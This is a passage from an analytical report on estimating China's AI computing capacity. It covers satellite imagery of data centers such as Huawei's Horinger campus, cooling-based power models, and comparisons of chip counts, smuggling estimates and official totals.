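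The images could not show who the tenant was. Epoch AI listed VNET as the owner of the chips until October 30, 2026, when it changed the owner to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and marked this as speculative. The tenant's identity matters for policy because Washington is much more interested in a leading AI developer with the equivalent of 123,000 H100 chips than in a landlord with the same capacity.

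Local governments sometimes supply dates that imagery can't. At Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. About three years later, a local government announced the "completion acceptance filing" for one building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats the filing as a sign that the structure was finished, and images from August 2026 support this because they already showed little construction activity there. Epoch AI assumed that installing servers would take three more months and put the opening in late December.

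News reports can narrow the search to one city. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* described a "data island" at Wuhu, near Shanghai, with data centers for Huawei and the three big state telecom companies, at a reported cost of $37 billion. A reader would know to look for large new buildings on farmland near Wuhu and could expect several owners side by side.

Analysts can also use Chinese industrial policy to decide where to look. Under the "East Data, West Compute" program, the government named regional hubs for data centers and ordered the largest centers to be built mainly in western regions with plenty of clean energy, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. A 2023 document calls for 60% of new computing capacity to be in the hubs. Three of Epoch AI's five Chinese sites are in Inner Mongolia. Analysts also need to look elsewhere, because Strider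 and SCSP found at least one center in every province-level region except Tibet.

The American sites in Epoch AI's database are often much better documented than the Chinese ones. A US data center with diesel backup generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may list the number and capacity of the generators, name the owner and even include blueprints. Epoch AI notes that permits are often unavailable online, especially outside the United States. Chinese notices and ceremonies provide some of the missing information, but a notice that a building is complete is much less informative than a list of its generators. Without permits, Epoch AI also has trouble forecasting how far a site will expand, particularly before construction starts.

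Analysts sometimes spot a data center in satellite imagery before they find it in written sources. Epoch AI was looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, when it came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. The same could happen in a Chinese cluster such as Ulanqab, where several companies are building. Imagery can also reveal changes to an old site. Alibaba opened a large facility in Zhangbei County in 2016, according to *Mapping China's inland data centers*, a guide from the newsletter Sinocities. Epoch AI's images show chillers being added to buildings at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus in 2024 and 2025. An upgrade like that may go unannounced, and if Chinese sources call the site a cloud data center, a search for Strider and SCSP's two terms would miss it.

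Documents, however, can reveal sites that optical satellites would miss. Strider and SCSP describe a data center 30 meters under the sea off Hainan. Its capacity is two EFLOPS, or perhaps 2,000 H100e, which is too small to matter much to a national total.

Analysts can also start from commercial directories, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that these vary in completeness and accuracy, and recommends imagery as an independent check. Data Center Map, one of the directories it names, gives a useful construction schedule for the Envision Galaxy campus, from April 2025 to December 2027. But it also lists a total investment of 3,000,000 yuan, consisting of 900 million yuan of the owner's money and a loan of 2,100,000 yuan. These figures add up only if the total is 3 billion yuan and the loan is 2.1 billion, so the listed units are probably wrong. The corrected total is about $410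 million, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the campus at $4.5 billion. Epoch AI's figure includes the chips, and the directory's may not.

### Paid data and smaller publishers

SemiAnalysis sells its model of the data center industry to clients, but some of its numbers appear in the trade press. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest campuses by the newsletter Data Center Richness, quotes SemiAnalysis's estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than a gigawatt of capacity, about 500 megawatts of it for AI. Satellite images cannot show this split between AI and ordinary cloud work, so it would help to know how SemiAnalysis estimated it.

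The figure is hard to compare with Epoch AI's because the two sources draw site boundaries differently. SemiAnalysis groups several Google campuses around Columbus, most of them in New Albany, while Epoch AI has separate entries for Google Columbus and Google New Albany. The two could agree about every building and still publish different totals for the largest site.

In a dispute over export policy, each side needs to examine the other's evidence, so an open estimate with visible errors is more useful than a private one that may be better. Paid research does have advantages. Subscriptions can fund more images and analysts, and a firm that doesn't publish its sources may be able to use some that a public database can't. Investors who lose money on a bad estimate also have a strong reason to complain, though the public would not normally see the correction. When Epoch AI nearly halved its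 estimate for Wuhu, a public log showed the old and new figures together, and readers could see that the chips had changed and the buildings had not.

Smaller publishers mostly provide context. Sinocities' guide explains where the inland clusters are and how they developed. Tao's survey, written for the consultancy Sinolytics, covers official targets and regional policy. Both are good starting points for a foreign reader, but neither is a substitute for a site-by-site estimate of compute.

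### Borrowed numbers

Epoch AI's license encourages copying, and many others have copied its data. GDELT Cloud's *AI data centers* offers the data to customers on certain plans, with totals for each country. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* names the same data as the baseline for its tracker of data centers and their government approvals. Someone who looked up a Chinese site in all three sources would therefore have only one independent estimate.

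Copies can also make an estimate look more certain than it was. A version of the database republished by Globaia lists 213,211 H20 chips at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus. Epoch AI estimated that number from the cooling equipment and an assumption about the chip type, and an error in either could change it by far more than the last few digits.

News coverage introduces errors of its own. Epoch AI had found sites that accounted for roughly 15% of the AI compute delivered globally, but Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, attributed that share to sites too obscure for Epoch AI to find. Epoch AI's work on Horinger relied on satellite images, company disclosures and a notice from the local government, but Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* said it had used no official data, only what was visible from the sky. Mistakes like Xataka's make the findings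 seem more independent of Chinese officials than they are.

Even careful analysts share inputs. Tao's figures for the American and Chinese shares of world compute, about 70% and 15%, come from Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the same Chinese share, and its data on clusters came mostly from company disclosures and media reports. ChinaTalk's chip count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, uses Epoch AI's definition of an H100 equivalent. This lets readers compare the two organizations' estimates, but any flaw in the definition affects both. Epoch AI in turn cites a SemiAnalysis figure as one of its sources on how much extra power data centers need for cooling and other overheads.

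The most important overlap is within Epoch AI, whose map of data centers relies partly on its own chip estimates. Epoch usually can't identify the chips at a site, so it infers them from its estimates of which companies own which chips, allowing about three months between sale and installation. It also uses its estimates of chip sales to judge how much of the world's compute the map covers. If Epoch has overestimated Huawei's sales of a particular chip, its chip count and its map of Huawei's sites could both be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

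Strider and SCSP's estimate of China's AI capacity, 750 EFLOPS, is close to two others largely by coincidence. A 2024 report by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur gave 725 EFLOPS, and the official total for June 2025 was 788. Those two figures are meant to measure capacity that already existed, at 16-bit precision. Strider and SCSP's total mixes 16-bit and 32-bit figures, and more than half of it comes from centers that hadn't opened.

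## How is the computing capacity of one Chinese site estimated?

Epoch AI has published one of the best-documented estimates of a Chinese site's computing capacity, for Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the campus's capacity in August 2026 at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Satellite images are good evidence about the buildings and fair evidence about power, but the chip part of the estimate relies on Huawei's specifications and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's sales.

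### Which buildings hold AI chips?

The campus's three zones (West, South and North) have nearly identical three-story buildings, but the rooftop equipment differs greatly. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares two North zone buildings with two in the South zone. One North building had three cooling towers and several small air-cooled chillers, and the other had no visible cooling equipment. The South buildings had many more of both. AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, and nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a building with so little cooling is unlikely to hold many of them. Epoch AI therefore left the North zone out of its estimate.

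The North buildings might have been unfinished, but their cooling equipment hadn't changed for at least six months. They could still hold a few AI chips, which the estimate would not include.

Heavy cooling shows only that a building contains many hot machines. For evidence that the machines do AI work, Cottier and Bye relied on Huawei's own documents, which describe "hypernode" servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

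Cooling equipment may be a less reliable guide to computing capacity at other Chinese sites. The Envision Galaxy campus in Ulanqab runs liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers on a single water loop and has no conventional central chiller plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a reporter's visit to a 100,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou that uses immersion cooling and fits in a hall of about 2,000 square meters. That hall would cover only about 20 pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image. The heat still has to leave the building, so some equipment should be visible nearby, but an analyst searching for giant halls might not look there.

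### Is anything running?

The best sign of activity at Horinger is a colored blur on the cooling fans. Satellite cameras commonly record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color. Epoch AI used this blur to judge that Building 1 was running by June 11, 2025, Building 4 by May 12, 2026 and Building 5 by August 18, 2026.

Water vapor is another clue. An image from March 5, 2026 appeared to show vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet operating at full capacity because it had no visible vapor and a crane still stood over it. The crane is probably the better evidence, because vapor may not condense visibly in warm or dry air even when a tower is working.

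In May, Epoch AI also pointed to cars parked in front of Building 4. The Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles a poor indicator of activity, since they show only that staff are probably on site. Staff would also be there to install the servers, so the cars add little to the evidence from the fans.

None of these clues shows how many servers are running, because a half-empty building needs cooling too. The dates are also approximate. Building 5 still needed some work on May 12 and was running in the August 18 image, so it could have started at any time in between. The published estimate jumps on the date of that image, although Huawei presumably installed the chips gradually.

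### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates power with a statistical model based on manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. Epoch AI then calculates:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

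The overhead is there because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, which are not computing equipment.

At Google's site in Omaha, a building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same equipment lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons per minute for each cooling-tower ton, and 4,396 watts per ton:

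$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 212 \text{ MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Omaha is one of only two places where Epoch AI could check the model against a known cooling capacity, and it reports that both estimates were nearly perfect. Elsewhere, it compared the model with less direct evidence, such as the power needed for a known number of chips, and the estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference values. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on this reference data, so the errors at a new site could be larger.

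The product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be as high as twice or as low as half the model's value. Jacobs reported that Epoch AI attributes this difference to fan speed. A faster fan removes more heat by moving more air, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts cannot determine fan speed from images. Epoch AI thinks errors that large are rare, and expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

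Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. An analyst would probably notice an error that large, but might miss one of 50%.

At Horinger, the model gives 286 megawatts of IT power for four buildings, including Building 2, which was not yet running. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4, the true figure is between 204 and 400 megawatts. Xataka reported two other estimates that Epoch AI used as checks, 304 megawatts from the substation and 230 from the backup generators. These support the cooling estimate if they refer to IT power, but less so if they refer to total power. Epoch AI usually assumes that total power is 1.4 times IT power outside the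 biggest cloud companies, so the two figures would then mean about 217 and 164 megawatts of IT power.

The directory lists only 216 megawatts for the same four buildings, because Epoch AI multiplies their capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That area probably includes many data centers that aren't Huawei's. Baxtel's page on the campus, *Huawei*, lists China Mobile and China Telecom facilities within two miles. Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller than their neighbors because AI chips are scarce, or emptier because the buildings are new.

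This adjustment also makes Horinger harder to compare with other sites, because Epoch AI's general formula has no discount for empty racks. Without the discount, the estimate for the three running buildings would be about 224 megawatts and 107,000 H100e.

### From megawatts to chips

Huawei's campus is an easier case than most, because Huawei designs AI chips and presumably uses its own. Cottier and Bye estimated which ones it uses from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They estimated that Building 1 has a mixture of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs, and that the other buildings have only 910Cs.

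The site was estimated to be running about 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs. According to Huawei's disclosures, a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, so the 910Cs account for about 80,000 of the site's estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents.

The number of chips is at least consistent with the power. Dividing 170 megawatts by 113,000 chips gives about 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system at nearly 600,000 watts, or about 1,560 watts per chip. But this only shows that the buildings could power that many 910Cs. If they contained Nvidia H20s, and Epoch AI's ratio for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus applied, 170 megawatts would provide only about 32,000 H100e.

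Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei had enough chips. By the end of March 2026 it had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs, so Horinger would have needed about 11% of them. This makes the estimate plausible, though Huawei could also have sent those chips elsewhere.

Epoch AI's published series rises as each building opens:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
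| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 1, 4 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 1, 4, 5 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 351 | 141,000 |

The directory also gives a capital cost of $6.4 billion as of August 2026. Epoch AI calculates this cost from IT power, at a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so it is not an independent check on the power estimate.

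### What will Building 6 add?

Building 6 was still under construction in August 2026, so analysts could not use finished cooling equipment to estimate its power. Epoch AI started with the chips instead. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerator cards and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumed the 950DT version because of the timing, and applied the same 76% occupancy:

$$100{,}000 \times 0.76 = 76{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

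The projected total rises from 104,000 to 141,000 H100e when the building opens, an increase of 37,000:

$$\frac{37{,}000 \text{ H100e}}{76{,}000 \text{ chips}} \approx 0.49 \text{ H100e per chip}$$

That is close to the chip's specification. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the 950DT at 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, which works out at 0.51 H100e.

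The 950DT is newer than the 910C but counts for about a third less in H100e, probably because H100e can be calculated from either of two kinds of 8-bit arithmetic. The 950DT's rating is for floating-point numbers, which developers generally prefer for training, while the 910C's is probably for integers. The 950DT may therefore be better for training despite its lower H100e figure.

The projection changes a great deal with the chip and the occupancy. The table shows what Building 6 would add, in H100e, if it held 100,000 cards at full occupancy:

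| Chip | H100e per chip | 50% occupied | 76% occupied | 100% occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 0.49 | 24,500 | 37,000 | 49,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 38,000 | 58,000 | 76,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | 1.01 | 50,500 | 77,000 | 101,000 |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest, and the campus total would range from about 128,000 to 205,000 H100e. The 960DT is plausible because Huawei plans to release it in early 2027, about a year before Building 6 is due to open. The 910C seems unlikely in a building reportedly intended for the 950 series.

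Occupancy could well be lower than 76% if chips remain scarce. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company couldn't make enough chips to meet demand in China, Tom's Hardware reported. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at its own data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is more than twice as many as Epoch AI expects in Building 6.

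Another reason to doubt the projection is that it adds 135 megawatts for Building 6, while Building 5, the largest so far, has 83. If Building 6 also had only 83 megawatts, it could run about 47,000 950DTs at the same power per chip, or 23,000 H100e. Images of the finished cooling equipment should settle much of the uncertainty about the building's power.

Epoch AI also estimated the opening date by averaging the times two earlier buildings took: about two years from the start of the shell for one at Horinger, and 550 days for a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus.

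### Which inputs come from images?

The Horinger figures combine things that anyone with the images can check with things that outsiders have to take on trust:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number and type of cooling units | Satellite images |
| Opening dates of Buildings 1, 4 and 5 | Satellite images |
| Completion of Building 2 | Local government announcement, supported by images |
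| Use of the site for large AI models | Huawei documents, supported by the dense cooling |
| Performance of the 910C | Huawei disclosures |
| Rack occupancy of 76% | A reported figure for the whole New Area |
| Chips in Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales |
| 100,000 cards and Ascend 950 chips in Building 6 | Reports about the project, apparently Chinese |
| The 950DT version in Building 6 | Epoch AI's assumption |

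The August 2026 estimate relies on satellite images for the site's power and on other sources for its chips. The 2028 projection relies much more on reports about what Huawei intends to build. If Huawei exaggerated the number of cards in Building 6, satellite images might eventually show too little cooling equipment for them, but they would never reveal whether it exaggerated the 910C's performance.

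### Seven percent of Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye concluded that Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, that site had 1,112,000 H100 equivalents on 946 megawatts in August 2026. The gap is roughly 14-fold because Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much IT power and its Nvidia chips provide about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt.

Xataka took the comparison as evidence that China's bottleneck is chips, not electricity. That may be true, but one site isn't enough to establish it. Most of the gap comes from Colossus 2 being a much bigger site, and Huawei might have built a smaller one because it lacked chips, lacked customers, or preferred to spread its chips across more sites.

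The exact percentage isn't very reliable, though Colossus 2 is far larger than Horinger on any of the estimates. Horinger's confidence interval alone gives a range of about 3% to 13%. Without the discount for empty racks, the central estimate would be nearly 10%. Colossus 2 is also growing. By the end of November it had roughly 1.5 million H100e, which would reduce Horinger to about 5% of its capacity.

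Horinger's rank within China is much less certain. Cottier and Bye wrote on November 12 that only VNET's Ulanqab campus and Huawei's Wuhu campus were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Epoch AI had already cut its estimate for Wuhu to 53,000 H100e on November 6. Its estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus fell even more, from 130,000 H100e in June, well above Horinger, to 32,000 by early November. That cut probably reflects a different assumption about the chips, since Alibaba is unlikely to have removed three-quarters of its computing capacity.

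The 7% figure also compares one large Chinese site with the largest in the world, so it is a poor measure of the gap between the two countries. By Epoch AI's own estimates, nearly nine in ten of the 910Cs Huawei had sold were outside Horinger. The campus would hold about 3% of China's total computing capacity, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100e.

There may also be much larger Chinese sites. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center filled only with Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. The article cites a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed person. If the gigawatt is IT power and the chips are about as efficient as Horinger's, the completed site could hold around 480,000 H100e, six times Horinger's capacity. So far the evidence for this site is much weaker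 than for Horinger.

### Can images measure compute at all?

In late 2024, Heim and Pilz doubted that images reveal much about chips or power consumption. They knew the industry well, having published a broad survey of it, *Compute at Scale*, in 2023.

To estimate computing capacity at the Horinger site, Epoch AI inferred the type of chip from sales, then inferred the number of chips from the type and the site's power. It didn't measure power consumption. A building's fans show that it is running, and its cooling equipment gives a rough limit on how much power its computers can use.

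Heim and Pilz's objection is weaker against that limit. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had labeled a planned substation as 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists saw another substation of roughly the same size in a later image and inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the additional capacity the utility had announced for the site. The inference was sound, but it depended on a labeled substation for comparison, which an analyst may not have for a site in Inner Mongolia.

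In *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, SemiAnalysis made a similar inference from cooling equipment. It counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025, estimated that they provided about 200 megawatts of cooling capacity, and concluded that this could support roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Elon Musk also gave a figure of 110,000 GB200s for the site, according to Jacobs. The agreement is encouraging, although SemiAnalysis may have known Musk's figure when it made its estimate.

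The Federation of American Scientists defends such estimates in a report that is not fully independent, because its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database. The report cautiously recommends satellite images for verifying construction and visible equipment "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities". Heim and Pilz could probably accept most of that. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a capacity estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two is worth having. Such an estimate is useful for comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 but nearly useless for ranking Horinger against Wuhu.

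Satellite images are best for checking claims about construction progress. The Federation of American Scientists found that images of the Ajman data center contradicted Khazna's claim that the steelwork was finished. More than a month after that claim, workers were still covering the dark foundation layer with what looked like concrete slabs. Khazna had originally promised to finish within 15 months, which is unusually fast, so an analyst had reason to doubt the schedule even before looking at the images.

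The images did not show whether Khazna's claim of 100 megawatts of capacity was accurate. That figure came from the company's plan for 20 halls of five megawatts each. To check it, an analyst would need to count the cooling equipment, which builders usually install after the roof and walls.

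## How much of China's computing capacity do maps of sites miss?

Public maps of data centers miss most of China's computing capacity. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that the AI chips inside China equal about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, and that Chinese users rent roughly another million abroad. At the end of 2025, the five Chinese sites known to be on Epoch AI's map held between 2% and 14% of the capacity inside China, probably nearer the low end. Much of the rest is likely to be in small or older buildings, at large unmapped sites, or in chips that aren't running.

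### Counting chips instead of buildings

A site map adds up the data centers that analysts have located. A chip count adds up the chips a country has made, bought, smuggled or rented, wherever they are. ChinaTalk's count has four parts:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
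| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports, because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal much of what they sold to China. Nearly half of the legally imported compute comes from 1.5 million H20s. The estimate excludes orders for the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip that Washington later agreed to license. None of the H200s ordered had reached China when Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* appeared. US regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations.

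Huawei accounted for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese-made chips, and nine smaller companies accounted for the rest. ChinaTalk considers these unit counts fairly good but doubts that Chinese chips always deliver their advertised performance.

The range for the total looks too wide on ChinaTalk's own assumptions. Its low end is almost exactly the sum of the four low figures, and its high end is almost exactly the sum of the four high ones, but all four estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. However, the four ranges allow only for the errors ChinaTalk considered.

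### Estimating what smugglers moved

For the smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk used Monte Carlo simulations. The analyst chose a range of plausible values for each uncertain input. A computer picked a random value from each range, calculated a total, and repeated this 200,000 times. The middle result became the central estimate, and the spread of results gave the range. The analyst's choice of input ranges limits how accurate the estimate can be.

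The 2024 smuggling figure comes from CNAS, which multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sold in a year. Its median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range from about 17,500 to 780,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses much of this method, along with CNAS's ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller.

ChinaTalk counted every chip in CNAS's estimate as a full H100. But about a third of them were older A100s, and Epoch AI converts the same estimate to only 103,000 H100 equivalents. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

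ChinaTalk ran its own simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The median had been 240,000, but ChinaTalk raised it by 30% after US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's own estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started with public allegations covering about 282,000 H100e, nearly nine-tenths of it from two cases involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The Supermicro indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. Epoch AI reduced the total to account for such doubts, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

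That last step matters most. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then averaged the result with a second estimate based on sellers inside China. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both draw on CNAS, so their estimates are not fully independent. Using Epoch AI's figure in ChinaTalk's count would raise the total inside China from 1.8 million to about 2.0 million H100e.

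### Does the demand estimate confirm the total?

A companion article by ChinaTalk approached the total from the other direction, by asking how much compute China's AI services need. It estimated that running finished models, for everything from chatbots to surveillance, keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, so it assumed 55% utilization, which implies about 431,000 H100e. It added 128,000 for training new models. Finally, it assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment:

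$$\frac{237{,}000 / 0.55 + 128{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million H100e}$$

The two analysts did not share their totals until both had finished, so neither adjusted a figure to fit the other's. But the match depends on the 20% estimate, which comes from conversations and other people's guesses. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. If 20% is the share of chips working at any moment, the total should be the number of working chips divided by 0.20. The working chips are the 237,000 H100e serving users and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 doing training, which gives a total of only about 1.4 million.

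The two totals may also measure different things. The chip count includes a million H100e rented abroad, while the demand article describes its result as China's stock of chips. If the article means only chips inside China, the comparable chip count is 1.8 million H100e, and the two estimates no longer agree closely. The similar totals are therefore very weak confirmation. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

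### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own total. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's chip count cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflops is 10¹⁵ calculations per second). The National Data Administration, which is responsible for data policy, gave the same figure in its June 2026 annual report, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

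The conversion again depends on numerical precision, because an H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones:

$$\text{16-bit: } \frac{1.59 \times 10^{21}}{0.99 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \text{ million H100e}$$

$$\text{8-bit: } \frac{1.59 \times 10^{21}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.8 \text{ million H100e}$$

The first result, 1.6 million, is the right conversion, because Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the NDA document says the figure is for 16-bit calculations. CCPIT's English summary doesn't give the precision, and neither does *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026), which describes an official survey. The first result is also close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China. The second is less than half of ChinaTalk's number, and would suggest either that ChinaTalk had counted far too many chips or that Chinese officials had missed a great many.

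The official series has a strange jump, however. The head of the NDA gave a total of 780,000 petaflops in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The total then doubled by the end of the year, although Tao reported that IDC had projected only 1,037,000 petaflops for that date. At 16-bit precision, the increase equals more than 800,000 H100e in a few months, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. Officials may have begun counting more facilities, or facilities that had not fully opened. Either would make the agreement with ChinaTalk less impressive.

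Even the NDA may directly measure no more than half of this capacity. In December 2025 its national monitoring system covered 857,000 petaflops (Gao 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). That is 54% of the year-end total, or less if the system also monitors ordinary computing.

### How much is on the map?

The end of 2025 is the best date for comparing the site map with the chip count, because ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate stops there and the mapped sites have grown since. Epoch AI puts Huawei's Horinger campus at 19,000 H100e on that date. Its figure for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, in the copy of the database republished by Globaia, was 16,000, and doubled on January 3. Together they held about 2% of the compute inside China:

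$$\frac{19{,}000 + 16{,}000}{1{,}816{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

The other three known sites are VNET's and Envision's campuses in Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu. Together they had 224,000 H100e by November 2026. If they had already had that much at the end of 2025, the five sites would have held 14% of the total. The three almost certainly had much less then, since construction of Envision's campus had started only that April.

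By November 2026 the five sites had grown to 337,000 H100e, but China had also acquired more chips. Cottier and Bye's estimate of Huawei 910C sales through March 2026 is 257,000 chips higher than ChinaTalk's, and those extra chips would add about 195,000 H100e. Even if China had obtained no other chips, the five sites would have held about 17% of its total, well below the 44% that Epoch AI estimates its map covers worldwide.

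Epoch AI's older estimate for Zhangbei, 66,000 H100e at the end of 2025, would raise the two dated sites' share from 1.9% to 4.7%.

Strider and SCSP's list covers somewhat more. Its operational centers, including phases that had not opened, would hold about 19% of ChinaTalk's total for computing capacity inside China, measured at 16-bit precision.

Chip counts can include computing capacity that maps of sites miss, but they don't necessarily show which company has it or where it is. Epoch AI (2026), for example, assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group.

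### Where is the rest?

Some of the capacity that maps miss is spread across hundreds of small sites. Jiangsu province had 284 data centers with a combined 65.51 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Assuming 16-bit precision, that is about 66,000 H100e, or an average of 230 per data center. The city of Beijing reported 60,000 petaflops, about 61,000 H100e on the same assumption, in the municipal government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). Together, Jiangsu and Beijing have slightly more compute than VNET's campus, the largest of the five Chinese sites on Epoch AI's map.

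Smuggled chips are probably scattered too. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. A room with 300 H100s needs less than half a megawatt, which would not noticeably change the cooling equipment on a large building. The owner also has good reason not to disclose smuggled chips.

Other chips share buildings with ordinary computing. By October 2023 China had legally bought A100s, A800s and H800s equivalent to about 217,000 H100e, or 12% of ChinaTalk's total for computing capacity inside the country. Many of them presumably went into data centers that were already open, which Epoch AI's map mostly leaves out.

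China also has large clusters that the map leaves out, so small and shared buildings explain only part of the missing capacity. The NDA counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025. Some campuses may hold several clusters, but the five on the map are unlikely to hold most of the 42.

Guizhou province, in the southwest, has dozens of data centers, including Huawei's largest, according to the Taipei Times (2026). None of the five known sites is there, so it is an obvious place to look for others. The Huawei complex may do mostly ordinary cloud work, but an analyst would have to examine its cooling equipment to find out.

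Gao reported that the government's eight official data center hubs hold 80% of China's AI compute. By that figure, searching only the hubs would miss a fifth of the official total, or about 320,000 H100e, which is nearly as much as Epoch AI's five sites had in November 2026.

Finally, a chip count includes chips that aren't running, such as those in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation, and ChinaTalk made no deduction for chips that have burned out. A site map may also include idle capacity. In a December 2025 image of Zhangbei, Epoch AI saw what looked like snow in the fan openings of some chillers, which suggested that they were off, because warm air from a working chiller would have melted it. The difference between the two methods has many ordinary explanations, so it is poor evidence that China is hiding giant data centers.

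### Compute rented abroad

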